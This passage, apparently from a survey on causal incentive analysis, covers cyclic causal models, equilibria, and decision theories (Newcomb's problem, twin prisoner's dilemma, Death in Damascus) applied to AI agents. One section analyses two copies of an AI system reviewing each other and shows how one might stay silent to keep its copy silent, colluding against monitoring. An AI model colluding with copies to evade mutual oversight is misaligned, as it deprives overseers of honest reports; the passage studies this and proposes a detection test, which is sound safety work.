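Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, keeps the equations and distinguishes what is true in every solution after an intervention from what is true in at least one. If the assistants cannot randomise, "the first assistant uses A or B" is true in every solution, but "it uses A" and "it uses B" are each true in only some. The distinction disappears if there is always exactly one solution.

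If a model's equations have no solution, any claim about all their solutions is trivially true. Matching pennies without randomising has no solution, so it is true both that the first player wins in every solution and that the first player loses in every solution. Halpern's language lets an analyst add the claim that a solution exists, which excludes such cases. But two people can still play matching pennies, so the absence of a solution shows only that the best-reply equations do not describe what happens when they do.

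Omitting a variable can also hide that a question has several answers. In one of Halpern's examples, setting X to 0 makes Y and Z each take the other's value, so Y can be either 0 or 1. An analyst who leaves out Z has to make Y a function of X alone, which gives Y a single value when X is 0.

Bongers and colleagues identify models in which these problems do not arise. They call a model uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every setting of the exogenous terms. A model is simple if the same is true of the equations for every subset of its variables, whatever values the other variables take. The model with two variables is simple whenever ab is not 1. The model with moderators has a unique solution but is not simple, because the equations for posts and polarisation have no unique solution once moderation is fixed.

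In a simple model, every question about an intervention or counterfactual has a unique answer, and analysts can leave out variables without changing the answers about the rest. They have to be more careful about reading independence from the graph, because d-separation, the rule behind the test for value of information, can fail in models with cycles. Bongers and colleagues show that it holds for simple models that are linear or have discrete variables. Other simple models need a stricter rule, σ-separation, which counts fewer paths as closed.

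*Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) suggests that Pearl's models had little influence on economics partly because they were poorly suited to optimisation, equilibrium and learning. Its alternative divides each variable into a setting, which influences other variables, and a response, which other variables determine. In the linear example, the response of X is a times the setting of Y, plus E₁, and the response of Y is b times the setting of X, plus E₂. Neither response feeds back into a setting, so both have values even if ab = 1. The system is in equilibrium if every response equals the corresponding setting, but the causal claims do not require equilibrium.

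White and Chalak also let the analyst partition the variables into groups, with different response functions for different partitions. The analyst can therefore study how the first assistant would respond to each choice by the second, and separately how the two would respond together to a change in the reward. The joint response has to be a single outcome, so the analyst must specify how the assistants settle on one equilibrium. An engineer who knows the assistants' algorithms may be able to do this, but someone outside the company usually cannot.

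Hammond and colleagues use a relation, not a function, to specify which decision rules an agent would accept, so an agent can accept several, as the indifferent player in matching pennies does. To answer a question about an intervention, they calculate the result in every equilibrium and report the whole set, so the analyst does not have to choose one equilibrium. The analyst can then check whether a claim is true in all of them, find the best and worst cases, or assign probabilities to the equilibria.

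Their job-market example has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree; any proportion of graduates | 5 |
| Hard workers, half the time | All graduates; four fifths of others | 4 |
| Everyone | All graduates; at most three fifths of others | 3.5 |

If we learn that the worker went to university, we can exclude the equilibrium in which nobody goes, so the expected payoff is 3.5 or 4. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the payoff depends on how likely the system is to hire a graduate. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the system could hire graduates with any probability q, which gives the worker 5q − 1.5 on average. Hammond and colleagues list only −1.5 and 3.5 as answers, but every value in between is also possible.

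If the announced lottery sends half of all workers to university, they get 4.25 on average, and this is the only answer. No equilibrium of the original game contains such a lottery, so an analyst could not have found this answer by studying workers who already behaved that way.

Comparing payoffs before and after an intervention is easy if the agents do not know about it, because we can make the comparison separately within each equilibrium. If they can adapt, the intervention produces a new set of equilibria, and the model does not determine which one would replace the old one. If both assistants used format A before the reward doubled, they earned 1 each. Afterwards they might each earn 2, 1 or 2/3, so their payoffs could rise, stay the same or fall.

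### Spreading a cycle over time

One reply is that real causes take time, so cycles come from careless description. Today's posts influence tomorrow's polarisation, which influences the posts of the day after. If we give each variable a separate copy for each day, every arrow points forward in time and the cycle disappears.

Halpern cites the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who argued in 1960 that systems of mutually dependent equations can have a causal interpretation. On their view, this interpretation comes from an underlying system without cycles, in which earlier values determine later ones. Equations with cycles either approximate that system or describe the state in which it comes to rest.

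For the linear example, the system over time is

Xₜ₊₁ = aYₜ + E₁ and Yₜ₊₁ = bXₜ + E₂.

If ab is between −1 and 1, the values approach the solution we found earlier. Otherwise they generally do not, even though the equations may still have a unique solution. With a = 1, b = 2, E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 0, the solution is X = −1 and Y = −2. But if both variables start at zero, X takes the values 1, 1, 3, 3, 7 and keeps growing. An analyst who solved only the equations without time would wrongly conclude that the recommender ends up showing fewer political posts than usual.

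The same can happen in games. Suppose two players of matching pennies each keep choosing the best reply to the other's last move. If both start with heads, they go through all four combinations and return to the start, so each wins half the time. One of Halpern's examples has the same equations, X = Y and Y = −X, but allows the value 0 as well as 1 and −1. The only solution is then X = Y = 0, but players who start anywhere else never reach it.

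Timing can also determine the outcome. Suppose our two assistants start with different formats and each switches to the format the other is using. If they both switch every round, they never match, but if they take turns, they match after one move. A diagram that includes time therefore has to specify when each agent acts. A developer may know this for a training procedure but is unlikely to know it for the users of a platform.

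When agents choose simultaneously and only once, adding time to the model does not remove their mutual dependence. Neither agent's choice causes the other's, so there is no sequence of influences to spread over time, but each agent's best choice still depends on what the other will do. Hammond et al. and Mishra et al. therefore keep the cycles between decision rules.

### A recent model of decisions over time

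*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* turns the idea of separate periods into a general method. The analyst draws an acyclic diagram for one period and specifies which values at its end become the starting values of the next, so the same diagram can represent any number of periods. A discount variable determines how much later payoffs count.

The values that pass between periods have to include everything from the past that matters later. In the paper's example, a consumer who spends more today has less money tomorrow. If past spending also forms a habit that makes the same spending less satisfying, the model has to pass on the habit as well as the amount of money left. Similarly, a model of a recommender that passed on the accounts a user follows but not the user's opinions would miss some effects of the recommended posts.

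The paper does not assume that agents remember everything relevant, and even makes remembering a choice that carries a penalty, so mutual dependence can arise again within a single agent. Suppose an agent stores a file in one of two folders and later has to find it after forgetting which it chose. The best place to store the file depends on where the agent will look, and the best place to look depends on where it stored the file. Hammond and colleagues say that an agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules have no such cycle.

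Changing patience can have a similar effect. An agent that values the near future especially highly may abandon its own plans later, so it has to treat its future self almost as another player. The paper cites a result by Krusell and Smith that such a game between present and future selves can have a continuum of equilibria. The paper covers only single agents and leaves systems with several agents to future work.

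### Intervening before or after a system settles

Designers often care about the long run, but analysing a diagram of a system after it has settled can give wrong answers about interventions, as the computer scientist Denver Dash showed in 2005. Setting a variable and then letting the system settle can give a different result from letting the system settle and then setting the variable in the equations that describe its settled state.

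For example, suppose that without moderation, political posts would lead to 150 complaints a day and apolitical posts to 120. Each unit of moderation prevents one complaint a day. The platform adds moderation while there are more than 100 complaints a day and reduces it while there are fewer. Complaints settle at 100 a day whichever posts the recommender shows, with 50 units of moderation for political posts and 20 for apolitical ones.

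The settled system has two equations. One sets complaints to 100, and the other sets moderation to the number of complaints the posts would cause without moderation, minus 100. If we set moderation to 20 while the recommender shows political posts, the settled model still predicts 100 complaints, because its equation for complaints does not include moderation. If we instead fix moderation at 20 in the original system, the platform can no longer adjust it, and there are 130 complaints.

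The order also affects the recommender's incentives. Suppose the recommender gains utility from clicks and loses utility for each complaint. Complaints settle at 100 either way, so it shows political posts, which get more clicks. The settled diagram has no path from moderation to complaints, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on moderation. In the original system it does have one, because it benefits from political posts only if they cause the platform to moderate more. If moderation were at the level that apolitical posts would have produced, political posts would lead to 130 complaints and lower utility.

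The settled model is still right about some things, such as the long-run effect of posts on complaints. But data from the settled system would support the misleading diagram, since complaints stay at 100 while moderation varies. To detect the missing arrow, an analyst has to observe the system while it is adjusting, or stop it from adjusting.

### What an arrow in a cycle means

Interventionists can interpret arrows in both directions, because setting posts and setting polarisation are separate experiments that break the loop at different places. Both arrows make sense even if ab = 1. Total effects are harder to interpret, because the experimenter has to decide how long to wait and the system may never settle.

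On Lewis's account, causes and effects are particular events, so Monday's posts can influence Tuesday's opinions, which influence Wednesday's posts. An arrow in a cycle summarizes many such claims. The account also offers a natural way to choose among equilibria. If two assistants have both used format A for years, the closest world in which one of them receives a different file today has the same history, and the other assistant still expects A. If the agents have never played before, the closest worlds may include several equilibria, and the account then gives no single answer about what would happen.

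Process theorists can treat feedback as signals that travel in both directions at different times. In the moderation example, an engineer could find that complaint reports go to the program that assigns moderators, and that moderators remove posts before users complain. This would reveal the arrow missing from the settled diagram. But when two players choose separately, there may be no signal between them, even though each player's best strategy depends on the other's.

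### Which incentives survive

The graphical tests are of little use inside a cycle that contains the decision. Every variable in the cycle has directed paths both to and from the decision, so the tests for response incentives and instrumental control incentives cannot distinguish between these variables. Value of information does not apply to any of them, because its definition excludes variables that the decision influences.

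Cycles cause fewer problems for the definitions themselves, though some definitions are affected more than others. When we test for a response incentive, the intervention breaks any loop through the variable, so the answer is often unique. But the definition also refers to optimal policies, which exist only if each policy has a definite expected utility.

Instrumental control incentives are harder to define. Suppose the recommender observes opinions while also influencing them. When we replace the user's opinion with the one that different posts would have produced, we could keep the posts the same, or keep the policy the same and let it choose new posts for the new opinion. These two methods can give different results. The choice doesn't arise in an acyclic diagram, because the decision cannot depend on its own effects. Separating the variables by time removes the ambiguity. The recommender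 can then have an incentive to use this week's posts to influence next week's opinions, which it has not yet observed.

The value of control can be negative when other agents can adapt. A single agent never loses by being able to set a variable, because it can leave the variable as it was. In a game, other agents may respond to its having this power, and their response can leave it worse off. The value of information can be negative for the same reason. Two farmers may agree to share their harvests while neither knows whose crop will fail, but if one of them is known to have a reliable forecast, the other has reason to refuse.

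When a game has several equilibria, an incentive can be present in one and absent in another, even though the graph and payoffs are the same. In one equilibrium of the job-market example, nobody goes to university and the system would hire graduates as readily as anyone else. The worker's choice makes no difference to the hiring decision, so the worker has no instrumental control incentive on that decision. In another equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the system would reject anyone without a degree. If the worker went to university but received the decision the system would have made without the degree, the worker's average payoff would fall from 3.5 to −1.5. The worker therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. To know whether the system encourages people to get degrees just to be hired, a designer has to find out which equilibrium the applicants and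 the firm are in.

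## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

To find an agent's best policy, an analyst supposes that the agent takes each available action in turn, while everything upstream of the decision stays the same. This treats the action as an intervention. But a real choice has causes, such as a person's character or a program's code, and other things in the world may respond to the same causes. In that case, the choice carries information that an intervention would not.

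### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

Evidential decision theory values each option by the payoff the agent should expect, given that it takes that option. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

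Causal decision theory instead treats the act as an intervention. The predictor has already left, so nothing the agent does can change the contents of the boxes. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The optimal policy in a causal influence diagram is also to take both boxes, because the decision and the prediction each have an arrow to utility but there is no arrow between them.

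### Which choices meet the conditions

A choice can count as an intervention even if it has causes. A recommender's code determines which posts it shows, but if the code affects clicks only through the posts, the choice meets all four of Woodward's conditions on an intervention. In Newcomb's problem the choice violates the third condition, M3, because the disposition that produces it also affects the payoff through the prediction. An experimenter who reads the air pressure and freely sets a barometer to match violates M3 in the same way, because the air pressure also affects the weather.

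Holding the shared cause fixed can remove this kind of violation. Suppose a recommender shows political posts mainly to polarised users, who click at different rates from other users. The users' opinions then affect both the choice of post and the clicks, but the recommender observes those opinions, so an analyst can compare political posts with other posts among users who have the same opinions. Some philosophers have hoped to treat Newcomb's problem the same way. If the predictor responds to an inclination that the agent can feel before choosing, then an agent who has noticed the inclination learns nothing more about the prediction from the act. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* that this does not always work, because the predictor may also foresee whether the agent will follow through on the inclination.

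Statisticians face the same question when they use causal models to advise on decisions. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) observe that structural causal models identify actions with interventions, and ask what could justify this. They start with models that only map each action to a distribution of outcomes, then look for assumptions, mainly about symmetry, that would justify a causal interpretation.

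### Three operations on one graph

A mechanised causal graph makes the disagreement easier to see. In the version that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw for Newcomb's problem, two paths lead from the agent's decision rule to the payoff:

- decision rule → decision → payoff
- decision rule → mechanism for the prediction → prediction → payoff

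The arrow from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism represents the predictor's skill, meaning that she would predict differently if the agent had a different rule. An agent can evaluate its options by performing any of three operations on this graph.

| Operation | Effect on the graph | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the decision | Every arrow stays, so the decision is evidence about the rule and the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
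| Intervene on the decision | The arrow from rule to decision disappears | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Intervene on the decision rule | The decision and the prediction both change | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An outsider could in principle measure all three quantities. The first requires only watching similar agents face the problem and recording what they take and what they win. The second requires an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. The third requires an experiment that assigns decision rules at random before the predictor makes her prediction. The interventionist account gives both experiments a clear meaning, but it does not determine which one corresponds to the agent's own choice.

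The graph also shows why the ordinary diagram is unreliable here. The mechanism for the prediction changes with the decision rule, the kind of hidden dependence that Kenton and colleagues warned about. The ordinary diagram gives the prediction the same probability whatever policy the agent adopts, so a designer who used it to choose a policy for a predictable agent would choose to take both boxes and usually end up with $1,000.

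### Conditioning on an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same formula. Both can maximise conditional expected payoff, but evidential theorists condition on the act and causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. The intervention has no causes in the model, so it gives no information about the prediction. On this view, the theorists disagree about what happens when someone decides, not about what makes a choice rational.

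In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock revisits this proposal and extends it to agents with crystal balls or time machines. He recommends using a causal model to state both the assumed causes and the decision maker's question. This is useful advice for designers because the right intervention depends on what they want to know. They have to intervene on the decision to learn what a system should do once the boxes are full, and on the rule to learn which system to build.

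But an agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that its choice is not an intervention, as Stern points out, because the predictor has a record of success with agents like this one. A defender of taking both boxes can reply that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the agent should therefore ignore the possibility that it is not intervening. This is a demanding requirement for an agent that cares about money. *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019) considers agents that are unsure whether they are intervening. Suppose such an agent averages the two calculations, weighting each by its probability. Taking both boxes gains it $1,000 if it is intervening and costs it $979,000 if it is not, so it should take one box unless it is about 99.9% sure that it is intervening.

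Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises three further problems. One is that there may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because her evidence about the disposition is imperfect. Then nothing outside the model directly affects the choice. Robots' choices may well be determined in this way, yet robots still have decisions to make.

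The wrong events may also qualify as interventions. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations are independent of the prediction, as the theory requires, but the agent does not control them, and they do not respond to its beliefs or desires. It is therefore hard to see why the agent should evaluate its options by supposing that they occur.

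The remaining problem, which Schwarz credits to Stern, arises when the agent is unsure of the probabilities in its causal model. Suppose an agent knows that smoking does not cause cancer, and gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, the probability that it intervenes to smoke and the probability that it gets cancer are both 0.9, and on the second, both are 0.1. Smoking and cancer are independent on each hypothesis, but intervening to smoke raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. Its probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 if it intervenes to refrain. The agent would therefore avoid smoking because of this correlation, even though it knows that refraining does not prevent cancer.

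Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, solves this with a variant of Lewis's formula:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(do(a) and K),

where each K is now a causal model with its probabilities. The agent weights the models by its credence before it acts, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 either way. Schwarz at first thought that this made interventions unnecessary, because an agent in Newcomb's problem could treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal models and then condition on the ordinary act. In a later post, *IDT again*, Schwarz retracted the suggestion. If a model makes the contents of the box certain, the arrow from the prediction to the contents does no work, and causal modellers usually forbid idle arrows. The agent is then left with a single model, in which it should expect the predictor to have foreseen its choice, and so even Stern's theory may recommend one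 box.

Foreknowledge also creates a problem. In an example from *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous to the baby. If she intervenes to smoke, her smoking would help explain the low weight, which makes the genetic condition less likely. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

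Incentive analysts avoid most of these problems because they replace the decision's function with a constant, as Pearl does, instead of conditioning on an intervention as an event. This replacement requires neither libertarian freedom nor a muscle twitch, but it assumes causal decision theory and so cannot be an argument for it. *Structural Decision Theory* (Wu, 2020) defends structural models as a more general tool than the analysis of interventions, especially for realistic decisions that mix several causal mechanisms. This defense concerns how to calculate what an act would bring about and does not settle whether a predictable agent should care about anything else.

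### Probabilities for one's own acts

Conditioning on an act ordinarily requires the act to have a nonzero probability. The probability that the box is full given that the agent takes one box is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that the agent takes one box. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, the calculation divides by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) therefore note in *Functional Decision Theory* that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box except to an agent that is certain it will take two.

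Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued, partly from how betting works, that agents cannot assign probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about. The odds at which someone would bet on an event usually measure how likely they think it is. But suppose an agent is about to take both boxes, and someone offers it $5,000 if it takes only one. The agent can now take one box and collect the money. Because the offer has changed what the agent will do, its willingness to accept doesn't measure how likely it thought that act was beforehand.

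James Joyce and Alan Hájek defended the view that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. Joyce held that beliefs about one's own acts are unusual because the agent can make them true by deciding, but are still beliefs. Hájek answered the argument from betting by distinguishing a belief from the way we measure it. If offering a bet disturbs the belief, we need a better measure, but we have no reason to conclude that the belief is absent. His reply seems right about betting, but it leaves open whether an agent should use these probabilities when choosing.

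Causal influence diagrams fit Levi and Spohn's view, since the decision has no probability distribution until the agent adopts a policy. MacDermott and colleagues, however, give the decision a distribution because they could not otherwise compare evidential decision theory with its rivals on the same graph.

Stern explores a stronger claim, that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance just before the agent decides. This would solve the problem of the uncertain smoker. If both hypotheses gave an intervention to smoke a chance of one half, the intervention would not be evidence for either. Stern doesn't insist that the claim is true. It fits software badly, because a trained recommender that reliably shows political posts would never make a genuine choice, and incentive analysis would not apply to it.

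The dispute matters less to an analyst than to a deliberating agent. Designers and predictors can easily assign probabilities to a program's acts, whether or not the program does so itself. But they need to know whether the program treats its own act as evidence in its calculation.

### Choosing the state behind the choice

Spohn recalls in *Dependency Equilibria* that he had been "a fervent defender" of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he switched to taking one box but remained a causal decision theorist. Ordinary decision models leave out the agent's state of mind, but his reflexive models include it as a variable to show how beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act. If the predictor responds to the same state, an agent that can settle its own state of mind influences both the act and the prediction, so ordinary causal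 reasoning favours taking one box. The same approach applies to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a large reward for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow.

Spohn's reasoning works best for an agent that can commit itself before the predictor examines it, or for a designer who chooses a program's decision rule before anyone inspects the program. An agent that hears about the boxes only after the predictor has left may be able to form a new intention, but this cannot change the state that the predictor examined.

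Huw Price (2011) instead uses Newcomb problems to motivate a modest subjectivism about causation, inspired by Lewis's suggestion that perhaps only a subjectivist can understand objective chance. This develops the agency theory that Price proposed with Menzies, in which a cause is an effective means for a free agent to bring about its effect. On such a view, whether the choice influences the prediction may depend on whose point of view we adopt. An experimenter who forces the agent to take one box will find that this does not affect the prediction. But when the agent itself chooses one box, it almost always finds the million, so from its perspective taking one box could count as a means of getting the money.

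If Price is right, causal claims cannot settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, because they already reflect what a deliberator treats as a means. An incentive diagram would then have to specify which agent's options its arrows describe. Designers have a practical reason to resist this, because they use a single diagram to compare many possible agents in the same environment, which they could not do if the arrows changed with each agent.

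### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Software can face a similar problem without an uncanny predictor, because anyone can copy a program. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and its psychological twin choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

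Lewis noticed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box. Defecting gains an agent an extra $1,000 whatever its twin does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and if both follow it, they leave with $1,000 each. Conditioning on the act favours cooperation, because an agent that cooperates should expect its twin to do the same.

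The two problems differ in what happens when we intervene on the decision rule. Suppose the twins are programs compiled from the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing the agent's policy" could then mean two things. It could mean changing the compiled program on one machine, as an engineer does by patching it. The source code is a common cause of both programs, and the patch leaves the twin's program alone:

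- agent's program ← source code → twin's program

It could instead mean changing what the source code produces wherever it is compiled. An intervention of this sort changes the twin's program as well, so the graph needs an arrow from one to the other:

- agent's program → twin's program

An agent that evaluates policies with the first graph will defect against its twin, even though the same reasoning leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor examines the agent's rule, so patching the rule in advance changes her prediction, but the twin runs its own copy of the rule, which the patch doesn't affect.

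### Logical causation

The second graph illustrates functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the twin computes the same function, the agent supposes that both outputs change together, so it cooperates. A good predictor contains an accurate model of the function, so the agent takes one box.

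Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if their designs differ. Neither calculator influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both as subjunctively dependent on the function they compute.

Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation in this way. In one example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, at least in its simple form, advises against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Functional decision theory permits it because the lesion does not compute or model the smoker's decision. Yudkowsky supports the distinction by arguing that, before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding promise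 to take one box, but would refuse to sign a promise not to smoke because it would not prevent cancer.

Causal decision theorists typically reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. This fairly answers the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't show that an agent standing before the boxes can still affect what is in them.

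A more serious objection, raised by MacDermott and colleagues, is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how observation or experiment could reveal what would follow if the same source code computed something else, as functional decision theory supposes. An engineer can edit the shared code, rebuild both programs and watch what happens, but this is an ordinary physical intervention on a common cause. We can often imagine what would follow from the theory's supposition when the twins are exact copies. It is much less clear how similar two programs must be before changing the output of one should change the output of the other.

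None of the three accounts of causation fills this gap. No event that meets conditions M1 to M4 could change the output of a fixed function on a fixed input. On Lewis's account, a different output is impossible, so any claim about what would follow from one is trivially true. Process theorists find no signal passing between the calculators. Anyone who draws a logical arrow therefore needs to explain what it means and how to test it.

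MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how they evaluate an option (by conditioning, physical intervention or logical intervention) and by whether they take the agent's observations into account. Updateful theories evaluate an act given what the agent has observed, while updateless theories evaluate the whole decision rule without first conditioning on any observation.

| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
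|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Act, by conditioning | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal | Act, by physical intervention | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Act, by logical intervention | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Rule, by conditioning | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Rule, by physical intervention | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Rule, by logical intervention | One box | Cooperate |

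Several rows agree here because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, but some of them would differ if both boxes were transparent. Updateless evidential decision theory is especially useful to analysts because it needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each rule, which they can estimate by observation. MacDermott and colleagues think it differs from functional decision theory only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the lesion problem. They suggest it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory when analysing the incentives of machine learning systems.

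### The same diagram with different incentives

MacDermott and colleagues note that some proposals for AI safety rely on several systems policing one another. Suppose a company runs two copies of a system and has each review the other's work. Each copy can report the other's faults or stay silent, without knowing what the other will do, and earns the following reward:

| | Other copy reports | Other copy stays silent |
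|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 4 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 3 |

In the causal influence diagram for either copy, that copy's utility has incoming arrows from its own decision and from the other copy's report. No path leads from its decision to the other copy's report, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on that report.

This is correct if the system is a causal decision theorist. Reporting earns it 1 more whatever the other copy does, so both copies report, as the company intended. If one copy stayed silent, the other would still report, so replacing the other's actual report with the one it would have made in that case changes nothing.

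The system might instead treat its own choice as settling what its copy does, either because it conditions on the act or because it follows functional decision theory. It then compares 3 for silence with 1 for reporting, and stays silent. We can extend the definition of an instrumental control incentive to this system by using the system's own way of supposing alternatives. If it had reported, the other copy would have reported too. Combining the other copy's report with the system's actual silence lowers the system's reward from 3 to 0, so the other copy's report now has an instrumental control incentive. The system stays silent in order to keep its copy silent, although no signal passes between them.

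Both systems have the same diagram and rewards, so the company cannot use these to tell which one it has built. It can look for evidence by changing the partner. If a system reports on an unrelated program but stays silent when told that its partner is a copy, even though both partners have reported equally often in the past, it is probably treating its own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose.

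## Decisions that depend on predictions of themselves

An agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without knowing what the predictor has put in the opaque box. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts and can deliberately prove the prediction wrong.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. If she is right 99% of the time, the box should be full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes only the second box and in 1% of the cases where it takes both. But an agent might take both boxes whenever the second is full and only the second whenever it is empty, which would make every prediction wrong.

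No probability distribution is consistent with both this agent's rule and the predictor's stated accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues explain that any diagram of the situation must contain a cycle. It needs an arrow from the prediction to the decision because the agent sees the boxes, and an arrow from the decision to the prediction to represent the predictor's accuracy. Allowing cycles does not help, because the equations have no solution for this agent.

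If an agent takes one box only when the million is present, either prediction would come true, so the agent's rule does not determine which one the predictor makes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which prediction to reveal.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by banning policies that would falsify the prediction. This works, but it is odd to forbid an agent from taking a box that stands open in front of it. MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the predictor predicts. She fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box upon seeing it full. Her prediction then depends on the agent's decision rule, the decision depends on the rule and on what the agent sees, and no cycle remains. Each of the four possible rules has a definite average payoff:

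| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |

The contrary agent in the third row usually finds the second box empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. The predictor was right about what the agent would have done with a full box, even though it took only one box. Under the repair, the predictor therefore cannot tell every possible agent what it will actually do, and can foresee only how an agent would respond to what she shows it.

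The best rule is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. But an agent looking at a full box would gain $1,000 by taking both. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend doing so, because the agent can already see the million and its choice gives no further evidence about it. Agents that follow either theory average $11,000, and would have preferred to commit beforehand to taking one box. Only the updateless theories recommend taking just the full box, because they evaluate the whole rule.

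Demski and Garrabrant show that rules can matter in this way even without an unusually accurate predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob's probability at one half and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever it is. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding her card costs her 25 cents, so an analyst who considered only the low card in her hand would recommend the worse rule.

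### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells the man he will come for him the next day, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

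Death does not reveal which city the book names, so the man cannot deliberately make the prediction false. Even so, Death could not give truthful warnings to everyone. The Alignment Forum article *Death in Damascus* gives the example of someone who would die by staying in Damascus but would flee safely to Aleppo if warned.

Suppose Death predicts the man's city correctly 99% of the time, survival is worth 1, and travelling to Aleppo costs 0.1. Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be there is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p. His choice cannot alter the book, so causal decision theory values his options as follows:

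U(stay) = 0.01 + 0.98p and U(go) = (0.99 − 0.98p) − 0.1 = 0.89 − 0.98p.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

If he is sure that he will stay, he should go, and if he is sure that he will go, he should stay. The two options are equally good when 1.96p = 0.88, so p, his probability of going, is about 0.449. The cost of the journey keeps p below one half. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which Death is a perfect predictor, life is worth $1,000 and the journey costs only $1, so the options are equally good at p = 0.4995.

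As in Newcomb's problem, an ordinary causal influence diagram keeps the prediction's probability fixed while the analyst compares policies, so there is always a best policy. But if the man adopts that policy, the probability in the diagram is usually wrong. The analyst could instead require that a policy still be best after the prediction adapts to it, but then neither always staying nor always going qualifies. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are defined by what is true under every optimal policy, so if no policy is optimal, every variable trivially has both.

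### Whether an equilibrium is a choice

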